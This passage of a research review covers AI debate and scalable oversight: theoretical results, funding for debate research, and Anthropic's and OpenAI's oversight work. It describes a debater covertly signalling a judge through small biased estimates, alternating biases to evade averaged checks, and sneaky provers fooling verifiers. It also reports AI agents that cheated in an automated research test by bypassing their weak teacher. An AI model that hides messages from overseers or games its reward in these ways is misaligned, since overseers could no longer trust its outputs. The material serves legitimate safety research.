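Other theorists had already shown that this can't work for every computation that relies on a black box. If the result depends on every human judgement being right, the judge has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore consider computations whose result stays the same if a small fraction ε of the judgements are wrong. To get a false result accepted, the AI system has to falsify more than that fraction, so the judge can look for errors by checking a random sample. If ε is 1%, a hundred random checks would find at least one false judgement about 63% of the time.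 The hard part is stopping the AI system from changing its records once it knows which ones the judge will check, so it has to commit to them early in the exchange.

This is close to Li and colleagues' condition. In both cases, checking takes little work when the conclusion has enough independent support to hold despite some mistakes, so this property may matter more than having an opponent. But the single-system method also needs an exact description of the whole computation in advance, which nobody could provide for an open-ended research project. In a debate, Alice can work out how to split a claim as she goes.

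Chen and colleagues suggest making human judgements more robust by taking the majority answer from several people, as a jury does. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 94% of the time. But voting can't correct a bias that all five share. Sampling research papers can't either, because a judge who overlooks a common statistical error will overlook it in whichever paper Bob picks. A jury is most useful when its members have different backgrounds, so they are likely to make different mistakes.

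### Learning what the judge accepts

The theorems about debate protocols assume that an honest debater can predict the judge. In practice, models have to learn to do this from verdicts during training. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, most of whom work at the Vector Institute in Toronto, study this problem in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026). In their setup, the debaters answer a series of questions and see only the judge's verdict on each debate, not the correct answer. They know the range of standards the judge might use, but not which one applies.

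The usual goal of winning as many debates as possible can fail here. In one example, Alice debates a single yes-or-no question and can use one of two arguments. With the first, the judge always reaches the right verdict. With the second, the judge accepts whatever Bob says. If Bob agrees with Alice, she can win with the wrong answer and the second argument, which leaves her no reason to change either. This happens a quarter of the time, and she then stays wrong permanently.

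Bob's behaviour counts as optimal under the usual worst-case measure, foolish as it looks, because Alice might be right every time, in which case he would lose whatever he did. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the debates that Bob could have won. This gives him a reason to object, and the expected number of wrong answers over the whole series falls to at most 1.5.

Even with this better goal, opponents sometimes learn more slowly than partners. In another constructed example, opposing debaters can be wrong half the time, while debaters who cooperate to learn the judge's standard make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues conclude that training models to cooperate deserves more attention. But cooperation removes one of the main safety reasons for using debate. Developers set models against each other because they can't assume that either one will seek the truth, and two cooperating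 models might mislead the judge.

Their results on judging errors are more worrying. In one case, cooperating debaters with a perfect judge make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many questions they face. If the judge gives about 100 wrong verdicts, every strategy leads to at least 150 mistakes on average. More generally, if the best learner would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, then for some sets of possible standards, k wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes plus a smaller term.

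The debaters are more vulnerable because a verdict is their only clue to both the right answer and the judge's standard. Lechner and colleagues built these examples to be difficult, so the examples don't show how fast errors would multiply with real judges. But they do show that a low error rate among judges doesn't guarantee a low error rate in the trained model, so a safety case would need separate evidence linking the two.

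### Winning honestly while sending a message

Holland and colleagues at CSIRO point out that a debate can end in the right verdict and still influence the judge in ways nobody intended. Suppose the question is whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater could use only true evidence to prove that it is, but choose evidence that also suggests poor maintenance was to blame. The judge would then reach the correct verdict but also form a view on a question nobody debated.

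They analyse this using the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice states a probability for each step. The judge has to tolerate small errors, because even an honest Alice can only estimate the probabilities. She can exploit this tolerance by moving all her estimates slightly up or down, depending on the message she wants to send. If the size of the shift, Δ, is smaller than 1/(16d), her chance of winning hardly changes. The information she reveals grows roughly with Δ²T, where T is the number of steps, until she has revealed the whole message.

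With d = 150, the shift has to be below about 0.04 percentage points. Ignoring constant factors, sending a single yes-or-no message would take nearly six million steps, so this trick is not much of a threat in a short debate. In ordinary language, though, a debater has far more freedom over wording, emphasis and the order of the evidence, and could probably send a message much faster. Pfau and Irving's work on unexploitable search deals with a similar freedom in writing programs.

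Holland and colleagues suggest a partial remedy that lets Bob also object to a consistent bias over many steps. By averaging the error over 100 steps, he can detect a bias about a tenth as large as he could in a single step. An honest Alice whose claim is true still wins at least 60% of the time, while one who shifts her estimates by more than the detectable amount wins less than 1% of the time. However, the judge has to do more work to check Bob's objection. Alice could also make her errors cancel out in the average by alternating between raising and lowering her estimates in a pattern that the intended reader knows.

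## Who pays for debate research

No funder publishes a figure for its spending on debate. Google pays for the work at Google DeepMind, where the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists Brown-Cohen among the safety staff. The two main funders outside the companies are the Alignment Project, an international fund led by UK AISI, and Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder. The Alignment Project featured debate prominently in its list of research problems, but its grants covered many subjects. Coefficient Giving has committed far more money, but to Resolution, an organisation that treats debate as one of several methods.

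### The Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the fund on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. It closed the first round to new applicants on 10 September, according to the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*. The first partners included two British public funders (UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency), the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the Canadian research organisation CIFAR. They also included two philanthropic organisations, Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures, and two companies, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic.

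The fund offered researchers grants of up to £1 million and computing worth up to £5 million, according to its launch announcement, which Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025) reproduces in part. Private investors could put venture capital into commercial projects, and UK AISI's alignment researchers would be available to discuss ideas.

The new fund's £15 million (roughly $20 million) was a lot of money by the field's standards. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* calculated that Open Philanthropy had supported about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the largest philanthropic funder of such work and also Transformer's main funder.

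On 20 February 2026 the British government announced more partners, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI Safety Institute, which brought the fund's total to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. UK AISI's announcement has no figures for Anthropic, Microsoft or Amazon. Some of them may have contributed computing instead of cash, since the fund offers cloud computing and credits for using AI models. CIFAR did publish its share. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four Canadian projects will each receive up to $165,000 a year, presumably in Canadian dollars.

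OpenAI's contribution may help pay for debate research, but it isn't evidence that the company favours debate or intends to use it. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI says that its $7.5 million doesn't influence which projects UK AISI selects. It lists complexity theory, economics, cognitive science and cryptography among the fields the fund covers, but doesn't mention debate. It also says it wants to support theoretical ideas that may not fit any one organisation's plans.

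### The debate problems on the fund's list

UK AISI published its research problems by discipline so that specialists could go straight to their own field. Debate is most prominent in *Computational Complexity Theory*, which has nine groups of problems. The first is entirely about improving debate protocols. It describes debate as "among the most promising candidates" for a robust method of scalable oversight, but says every existing protocol is insufficient in some way.

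That group contains ten questions, most of them about prover-estimator debate. One is how to bring back counterarguments, which that protocol removed. Another is whether theorists can design a protocol that stops a debater from withholding its best answer during training. UK AISI suggests letting debaters extend a correct but incomplete answer.

Arguments with a fragile step pose a harder problem. For example, a debater may have to restate a vague question in precise terms before collecting evidence, and if the restatement is wrong, the evidence is useless. The theorems assume that everyone knows where the fragile steps are, which UK AISI considers unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. It expects accidental mistakes at such steps to do less harm than deliberate ones. If theorists could make that idea precise, a protocol might need to rule out only the deliberate mistakes, and could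 then handle less stable arguments.

UK AISI also wants to know whether an unstable argument can be made stable. Computer scientists have proved that error correction can make a computation reliable even when its parts are unreliable. Nobody has shown how to do the same for an argument, such as one about whether an experiment was well designed.

Two more of the nine groups build on prover-estimator debate. One is about how to tell in practice whether several pieces of evidence are independent, and whether debate could settle disputes about their independence.

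The other continues to look for a definition of honesty that doesn't require correct answers. When a question has no perfect answer, the current theorems allow a debate to end with any output. UK AISI would prefer a protocol that at least returns the model's best guess.

It is harder to say whether a fourth group, on prover-verifier games, should count among the fund's debate projects. In these games, a trusted but limited verifier learns to solve problems by questioning a more powerful system that it can't trust. This is scalable oversight, but it doesn't need a second debater.

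In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, its introduction on the Alignment Forum, the AI Security Institute warns against taking the list's detail on debate as a sign that it planned to spend much of the money there. Many of the questions concern scalable oversight and debate because its own researchers and their collaborators had worked on those subjects. It hoped to describe other areas as fully in later versions, and it welcomed proposals on problems that weren't on the list. It also said that it had chosen areas it thought the AI safety community underrated, which implies that it thought debate theory was getting too little attention elsewhere.

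The list may also help debate research beyond the grants. One of its questions was whether prover-estimator debate used the right definition of stability, which is where Chen, Li and Xun later found the mistake in the main theorem. Whether the list prompted them to look is unclear. But publishing a precise question costs little, and people without a grant from the fund can answer it.

### What the fund chose

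The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in thirteen. It judged proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team strength. The winners came from eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

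The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* reports awards of over £27 million to more than 60 projects, with grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The average is roughly £450,000 per project. The February announcement doesn't divide the money by topic or give the size of each award, so debate's share can't be calculated from it.

The announcement describes three of the 60 projects, and none is strictly a debate project. The closest is from LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In its system, one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk that it deceives people or pursues a hidden agenda. The system resembles a prover-verifier game more than a contest between two debaters.

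The second project applies the economics of incentives and information to AI systems, and the third aims to make the results of training more predictable. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Germany announced a grant that will pay five researchers to study full time for two years whether models can tell when someone is testing them. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, announced that its researchers received two of the four Canadian awards, for work on making advanced AI systems more trustworthy and secure.

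These examples show that the fund supports work well beyond debate, but they can't show how common debate is among its other projects. UK AISI chose three of the examples to illustrate the portfolio's range, and the rest are projects that their institutions publicised.

Even a complete count of debate grants would be an imperfect measure of UK AISI's priorities. A call for proposals shows what a funder is willing to pay for, but the grants also depend on who applies and how good their proposals are. Very few people design debate protocols, so a funder could rank debate first and still receive few strong proposals on it. It might also fund debate research under another heading, such as cognitive science, if the project studied how people judge arguments.

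UK AISI originally planned a second round, and in March 2026 its *Our priority research areas* gave summer as the expected date for new applications. By August AISI had said on its website that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. Researchers therefore can't currently apply to the fund for work on its ten questions. AISI gave no reason for the change. Irving, Pfau and others had announced in June that they were leaving for Resolution, which may have left fewer people to run a second round, but this is only a guess.

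### The $160 million for Resolution

Coefficient Giving announced its $160 million grant to Resolution in July 2026. The funder's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment*, 2026). Resolution can count on $108 million, and the remaining $52 million depends on how well its hiring goes and how much computing it needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, and Coefficient Giving is the only funder so far.

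Resolution's grant is large even compared with others from Coefficient Giving. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes a $36 million grant from the same funder to Redwood Research, a non-profit known for its work on AI control. The base amount of Resolution's grant alone is three times as large.

However, Resolution hasn't said how much it will spend on debate. Its launch post lists five research areas, and debate is one of three methods under the first, scalable oversight. If Resolution divided the $108 million equally among the five areas, and then divided the scalable oversight share equally among its three methods, debate would get $7.2 million, nearly as much as OpenAI's entire contribution to the Alignment Project.

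Resolution has no such plan, and the real figure could be much higher or lower. It intends to start with only some of the five areas, and its research directors will have considerable freedom to choose what their teams work on, so the final portfolio will depend on who joins. The directors will report to Irving, who has worked on debate longer than almost anyone. But the founders also include researchers from Timaeus, a group that specialises in learning theory. Resolution has since merged with Timaeus, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*.

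The grant also doesn't establish what Coefficient Giving thinks of debate, because Resolution asked for money to pursue several theoretical approaches at once and to automate much of the research with AI. A funder could support that plan because it trusts the founders or likes the idea of automation, without having a strong opinion about debate.

Resolution can pass on a small part of its base funding to other groups doing alignment research. This money could fund debate theorists at universities, and the people distributing it would know the subject unusually well. But Resolution has so far described the purpose of this budget only in general terms.

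### Calls that don't name debate

Most other AI safety funding falls under broader categories or goes to different problems. Before it changed its name, Open Philanthropy awarded $15.7 million to academic projects on aligning deep learning systems. It listed Samuel Bowman, whose group later ran the New York University debate experiments, under "techniques for enhancing human feedback", and his entry did not mention debate.

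Open Philanthropy also recommended $100,000 for Jason Lee at Princeton to study scalable oversight through theory and experiments. According to Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University*, which reproduces the grant description, this was one of three grants for the work. The label "scalable oversight" is closer to debate, but we can't tell from it whether Lee planned to study debate, because the term also covers projects with no debaters. In SPAR's mentorship programme, for instance, Rishub Jain of Google DeepMind offered a scalable oversight project on how people and AI systems can work together to identify harmful conversations.

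In 2025 Open Philanthropy made a larger offer of $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas, according to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, a second-hand source. An equal split would give each area about $1.9 million, so being on the list would be weak evidence that any one area was a priority. *Coefficient Giving* also reports that Open Philanthropy spent around $50 million on AI safety in 2024, with 68% going to evaluations and benchmarks. That left about $16 million for everything else, including all work on oversight.

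Coefficient Giving's latest call, *Project Tailwind*, is for people who want to found ambitious AI safety organisations. It points to critical problems "that no one owns" and does not favour a research method. A group that wanted to develop debate could presumably apply, but it would have to persuade Coefficient Giving, which had just given Resolution $160 million, that debate was one of those problems.

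UK AISI has also run grant programmes with no visible role for debate. It opened its Challenge Fund in March 2025, two months before it published its debate safety case. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes awards of £50,000 to £200,000 for research on subjects such as cyber-attacks and the misuse of AI. Another programme supports 20 projects on risks to society and infrastructure. These programmes reflect the concerns of other teams at the Institute.

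The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes a similar focus on immediate risks in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees after calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agent evaluation and synthetic content. One project has "scalable" and "oversight" in its title, but it concerns networks of AI agents, so it may have little to do with helping a weak judge assess a stronger system.

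Much more philanthropic money may soon be available for AI safety. Stan writes that the next wave of funding depends on AI companies going public, and Resolution expects large sums from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. But debate research may not grow in proportion, because it has few experienced researchers who could lead new teams. Resolution says in its launch post that a shortage of such people already limits what AI safety funders can support, and admits that its own hiring could make the shortage worse.

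## Anthropic's early debate experiments and its present priorities

Anthropic trained language models to debate in 2023, almost three years before Google DeepMind published its own debate training. The results were modest, but the researchers thought they justified more work. Since the start of 2025, however, the company's alignment team has listed no article about debate on its blog, and its work on scalable oversight has used other methods. Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced a decision to drop debate, so outsiders have to infer the change from what it publishes.

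### Training a debater and a judge in 2023

The experiments worked towards a draft agenda that Samuel Bowman and Tamera Lanham had written for Anthropic and New York University. It differed from the 2018 proposal in several ways. The judge would read the whole exchange instead of focusing on one decisive point. Bowman and Lanham hoped this would make debate less fragile, although some questions would take an enormous amount of work to settle. The judge would train alongside the debaters, using questions with known answers. It could leave a debate undecided if neither side made a complete case, so an obfuscated argument wouldn't force a verdict.

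The 2023 experiments tested a simpler version to find out whether models at the level of Claude 2 were good enough for this kind of research. The researchers gave the judge a question with two possible answers about a long text that the judge couldn't see. Two copies of a debater model, which could see the text, each argued for a different answer. A program checked their quotations against the text, and the researchers told the judge to trust only the ones that matched.

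Each debater wrote a single opening statement without seeing the other's arguments, and tried to anticipate the most obvious objections. Anthropic used this format because models in its earlier attempts had failed to engage with their opponents and had lost coherence over several rounds. The debaters still competed for the judge's vote, but they could not point out flaws in what the other side had just said, and the chance to do so is a large part of debate's appeal.

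The debaters learned through reinforcement learning. For each answer, the judge produced a logit, a raw score that converts into a probability. If the scores for answers A and B are ℓ_A and ℓ_B, the rewards for the two debaters are:

r_A = ℓ_A − ℓ_B

r_B = ℓ_B − ℓ_A

If A scores 2 and B scores 0.5, the judge gives A about an 82% chance of being correct, so A's debater gets a reward of 1.5 and B's gets −1.5. The reward depends on how strongly the judge favors one answer, so a debater gains by turning a narrow win into a clear one. The researchers also added a reward from a model of human preferences but later found that training worked about as well without it.

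In the last experiment they trained the judge too. They taught it to predict the correct answer from the two arguments, using 1,586 questions for training and another 500 for testing. For comparison, they trained a "blind" judge that saw the question and the two answers but no arguments.

| Training step | Judge with arguments | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
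| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The blind judge did better than chance, presumably because some answers can be guessed from the wording, but training didn't help it with new questions. The other judge's lead over it grew from 5.9 to 10.7 percentage points, so that judge had learned something about using arguments, not just about guessing what a correct answer looks like.

The experiment didn't include consultancy, so it can't show how much the second debater contributed. Some of the benefit probably came from the quotations, as in other experiments with a hidden text. The judge also learned from correct answers, which a developer wouldn't have for the work that debate is supposed to supervise.

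Training made the debaters more persuasive. One researcher read about 30 debates without knowing which model had written them, and generally thought training had improved the arguments. But stronger debaters didn't clearly make the judge more accurate. Google DeepMind found something similar with prompted models in 2024. The judge also did much worse when the dishonest debater was stronger, and training the judge only partly fixed this.

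The researchers concluded that debate showed promise in a simple setting. They considered the lack of other tasks the biggest obstacle, and proposed a more demanding test in which they would train a judge on several tasks with known answers, freeze it, and then train debaters on an unfamiliar task to see whether the judge's verdicts became reliable there too. They also wanted to try human judges and to test whether debate would still work with models that were scheming against their developers.

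Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment covered part of this programme by training debaters against a frozen judge. But it didn't train the judge first, and it used only one kind of mathematics problem. Anthropic's combination of a trained judge and trained debaters is still unusual, although the models and the task are now very dated.

### Debate in Anthropic's plans and job advertisements

Anthropic researchers also contributed to debate papers led by others. Bowman co-authored the New York University experiments with human debaters, and he and Ethan Perez were among the Anthropic staff who worked on the 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues.

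Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, set out his view of the company's long-term task in *The Checklist* (2024). He called scalable oversight "the central pillar" of aligning the first AI systems that could replace people in any job done remotely. He saw the main difficulties as reward hacking, the limits of human attention and, to a lesser extent for now, scheming. Debate could address the first two, but he didn't mention it or recommend any other specific oversight method.

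Bowman was more specific about other research. He described interpretability as one of Anthropic's main distinguishing bets, and he thought that safeguards outside the model might matter as much as conventional alignment work, largely because progress on them is easier to measure. He also expected AI researchers of roughly human ability to do much of the work of aligning systems far more capable than people. Debate was designed for such systems, so if he is right, Anthropic has less reason to perfect it in advance, although someone will still have to check the AI researchers' work. He stressed that the piece did not commit Anthropic to anything and that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few of its major points.

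Anthropic's Alignment Science team published *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* in January 2025. Debate appears under two of the four topics in its scalable oversight section. That section is the fourth of six, after evaluating capabilities, evaluating alignment and AI control, though the team doesn't present the order as a ranking.

Anthropic mentions debate mainly under "recursive oversight", which means using AI assistance to turn a flawed reward into a better one and then repeating the process. Approaches include breaking a task into parts that people can check and setting AI systems against each other, as in debate or prover-verifier games. Anthropic says substantial work of this kind already exists and that the team would be "excited to see more". It puts more emphasis on whether a model's written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, which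 it calls "important but underexplored".

The other mention is in a proposed experiment. Researchers would start with a reliable reward, add systematic errors to it and tell the model about some of them. They would then train the model on the faulty reward, perhaps with debate as a safeguard, and measure its performance with the original reward. If debate worked, the model would still do the task properly despite knowing how to exploit the errors. In one respect this would be a tougher test than Google DeepMind's, where the model had to discover the judge's weaknesses during training.

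The recommendations are better evidence of the team's interests than of its work. In the introduction, the team calls them a "tasting menu" of open problems, many of which it would like others to study because it lacks the capacity. A year later, Anthropic was still referring applicants for its research fellowships to the list for examples of projects.

Anthropic's job advertisements are the only evidence that it might still want to run debate experiments itself. *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, from April 2024, lists multi-agent reinforcement learning experiments on "techniques like AI Debate" as a representative project. The same line appears in *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, which was online in January 2026, and in *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment*, posted that June. Because the wording is identical, it may be old text that nobody has revised, but the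 advertisements still make it harder to claim that Anthropic has ruled debate out.

### What the alignment team writes about

On 9 August 2026, the index of Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* listed 56 entries for 2025 and 2026. The table groups some of them by topic, based on their titles and summaries, and counts each entry once. Auditing means examining a model for hidden or unwanted behaviour, and monitoring means watching its output, reasoning or internal activity for signs of trouble. Automated research covers AI agents that do safety research and the risk that they might sabotage it.

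| Subject | 2025 | January to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing | 4 | 4 |
| Monitoring | 4 | 1 |
| Automated research | 1 | 3 |
| Debate | 0 | 0 |
| All entries | 37 | 19 |

Several entries could be classified differently. For example, Bloom, a tool that automatically tests models for chosen behaviours, could count as auditing. A looser definition would add entries on the other subjects but none on debate.

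The team has kept working on the problem debate addresses. In June 2025 it presented a way to bring out a model's skills without human labels, and in March 2026 it tested such methods under more realistic conditions. These methods are meant to get good behaviour from a model when reliable labels are scarce, whereas debate is meant to make the labels more reliable.

The count can miss debate work, because a paper can include a debate experiment without mentioning it in the summary. It is also a poor measure of staff time, since a released dataset counts as much as a project that took a year. The index omits Anthropic's 2023 debate experiments, even though it includes other work from 2022 and 2023, so Anthropic could be doing debate research now that doesn't appear there.

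### Automated researchers and weak-to-strong supervision

In Anthropic's most prominent recent work labelled scalable oversight, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), AI agents did the research, looking for better ways for a strong model to learn from a weak teacher. Such training is called weak-to-strong supervision, and it is the main alternative to debate in Google DeepMind's 2025 plan. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is 0 if the strong model does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it could have with training on correct answers. Google DeepMind's 45% figure for debate is a similar fraction, but its zero point is performance with ordinary AI feedback, so the results aren't comparable.

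Two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Anthropic then gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a place to run experiments, a forum for sharing results and a server that scored their ideas. It also suggested a different starting point to each copy, because otherwise they quickly settled on similar ideas. After five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000, the copies reached 0.97.

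The methods the agents found worked less well in other settings. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding, and it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Some agents also cheated. On the mathematics task, one found that the most common answer was usually correct, so it bypassed the teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries.

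In weak-to-strong supervision, unlike debate, nobody argues with the strong model or points out its mistakes, so it has to learn well despite its teacher's errors. A developer could use both, with debate to improve the labels it has the resources to collect and weak-to-strong methods for everything else.

Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because it gives agents a single number to improve. In principle, agents could search for better debate protocols the same way, using the judge's accuracy on questions with known answers as the score. But they might find protocols that suit only those questions, just as the weak-to-strong methods suited particular models and datasets.

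Anthropic also thinks the main bottleneck in alignment research could shift from coming up with ideas to evaluating them, and that AI-generated research might eventually become too strange for people to verify. This is close to the problem UK AISI hoped to solve with debate. For now, Anthropic recommends using tests that the agents can't tamper with and having people inspect the agents' methods and results.

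In August 2026, Anthropic used Claude to automate research on ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and sycophancy (a tendency to tell users what they want to hear). Claude searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on public benchmarks. Its methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. They closed an average of 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for methods proposed by six human safety researchers. The humans had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their proposals after seeing the results, so Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison.

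Another test was closer to the purpose of scalable oversight. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. The method used just over 2,000 training examples.

A weaker model had thus helped to align a stronger one without debate, but it relied on benchmarks to show which methods worked. Anthropic acknowledges that some failures may be too rare or too new for anyone to have built a benchmark for them, and that it didn't check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training. Debate is meant for work that has no benchmark, so good benchmark results don't make it unnecessary. They do give Anthropic a practical reason to put its effort elsewhere, because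 automated research already produces improvements the company can measure.

### Debate's absence from the safety roadmap

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets dated goals for some of its highest safety priorities. The version of 19 October 2026 mentions neither debate nor scalable oversight. In it, Anthropic plans for stronger security, automated investigations of cyber-attacks and close monitoring of its own AI development. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have systematic alignment audits, among other measures, in place by then.

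The roadmap also describes how Anthropic argues in its regular Risk Reports that its models are unlikely to carry out catastrophic sabotage. Anthropic believes its current alignment assessments and monitoring are enough to support that conclusion. Debate could contribute to such an argument only if Anthropic had used it in training or evaluation, and the roadmap does not indicate that it has.

Until October, the roadmap's only alignment goal was to make sure that Claude's training and behaviour followed the constitution Anthropic wrote for it. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the company planned to review a sample of training data and assess models with behavioural tests and interpretability. The review found nothing that existing checks had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. It then retired the goal in its current form while it considers which alignment goals would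 be most effective.

The roadmap is a poor guide to exploratory research, because Anthropic uses it mainly to coordinate large projects across departments and removes some details from the public version. A few people could be working on debate without the roadmap mentioning it. Anthropic says it will publish more of its thinking about alignment goals but hasn't said when.

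## OpenAI, where debate began, and its present safety plans

OpenAI researchers proposed debate in 2018, but by 2022 the company preferred a related method. It then trained AI critics, first as research and later for a code-review product. Its 2026 safety plans rely mainly on alignment training, containment and monitoring. They include no visible debate programme, but OpenAI discloses too little about its training for outsiders to rule one out.

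### Second choice in 2022

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, describes a plan with three parts: training models on human feedback, training models to help people evaluate AI output, and eventually training models to do alignment research. Debate appears once, in the second part, alongside amplification and recursive reward modelling. In recursive reward modelling, developers train AI assistants to help people judge a model's work, use the better judgements to train a stronger model, and repeat.

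OpenAI called recursive reward modelling its "main direction". It had already trained a model to criticise its own summaries, and people who read the criticisms found 50% more flaws on average. The criticisms also helped when people had deliberately written plausible but wrong summaries.

Staffing may have influenced the choice. The three people who first proposed debate had left by then, and Leike had worked on recursive reward modelling at DeepMind before he joined OpenAI in 2021 (Filan 2023, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*).

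The plan also required less of oversight than the 2018 proposal did. Leike, Schulman and Wu thought a method that works at every level of capability would be very hard to find. They wanted a system just good enough to speed up alignment research, with people reviewing what it produced. This depends on research being much easier to evaluate than to produce. They believed it was, but UK AISI's researchers questioned this in 2026.

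### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to carry out the plan, promising it 20% of the computing power the company had secured and giving it four years to work out how to align a superintelligence. Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led the team. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, welcomed the commitment but doubted that the plan made the hard parts of the problem any easier.

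In a forum discussion of *Introducing Superalignment*, someone asked whether OpenAI would keep working on debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling, and a member of the team said it would. He expected scalable oversight to play a large part in aligning automated researchers of roughly human ability, alongside interpretability and adversarial testing. He didn't understand why the obfuscated arguments problem had changed so many people's minds, because he had never seen good reason to think that any of these methods would scale indefinitely. He thought debate only had to work well enough to train the first automated researchers.

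OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, when Sutskever and Leike left. Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He moved to Anthropic to work on scalable oversight and related problems, and Schulman followed him there in August. Leike and Schulman were two of the three people who wrote OpenAI's 2022 plan.

### CriticGPT

The team's best-known oversight work appeared after the team was disbanded. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe CriticGPT, a GPT-4-class model that reads a question and an answer and points out errors in the answer. They credit the work to the Superalignment team's scalable oversight group and note that Leike had since left. The paper is evidence of what OpenAI was doing before May 2024, but it offers little evidence of what the company did afterwards.

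The researchers mostly trained CriticGPT on computer code:

1. Contractors took code written by ChatGPT and inserted a subtle bug. They were supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. The contractors compared several critiques of the altered code. They rated whether each one caught the bug, left out other serious problems, invented problems or complained about trivial ones.
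3. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the contractors' overall ratings, then used it to train the critic through reinforcement learning.

Inserting bugs gave the raters a known error to look for. Without one, they might have preferred a well-written critique that missed the main problem.

People preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors and over 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs. The human reviewers came from the group that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, had a median of five years' experience with Python, and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues are sure that some people could beat the model, and think these reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments.

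CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless, even though most of those tasks weren't about code. But it sometimes invented bugs, and longer critiques contained more inventions. The researchers therefore had it write many critiques and chose between them with a score:

score = reward-model score + length bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus favours critiques that report more bugs, both real and imaginary. Google DeepMind later faced a similar problem with its debate critic and set a word limit. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

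CriticGPT resembles half of a debate, because the model that wrote the code can't reply and doesn't learn from the critic's success. The critic is rewarded when people rate its critique as useful, so it has less reason than Google DeepMind's debate critic to attack correct work. Contractors provided the adversarial part of the training by trying to hide bugs from the critic. They could rate the critiques reliably because they had planted the bugs themselves. Rating critiques reliably would be much harder for work that nobody on the staff understands.

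McAleese and colleagues considered the hidden-story test common in earlier debate research a valuable "toy setting", but they wanted proof on realistic work. Their complaint was about the experiments, and a debate over ChatGPT's code could have addressed it.

### Solutions a weaker model can check

In the second project, OpenAI found that training a model to give correct answers to school mathematics problems could make its solutions harder to follow. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors checking heavily optimised solutions as checking less optimised ones.

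*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) proposes a game to prevent this. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A larger model, the prover, earns a reward for solutions that the verifier accepts, which must be correct when it plays the "helpful" role and wrong when it plays the "sneaky" role. The researchers then retrain the verifier on the new solutions and start another round.

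Over several rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People also got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, although they took no part in the training. However, the training also made the sneaky prover more convincing, and people got worse at judging its solutions.

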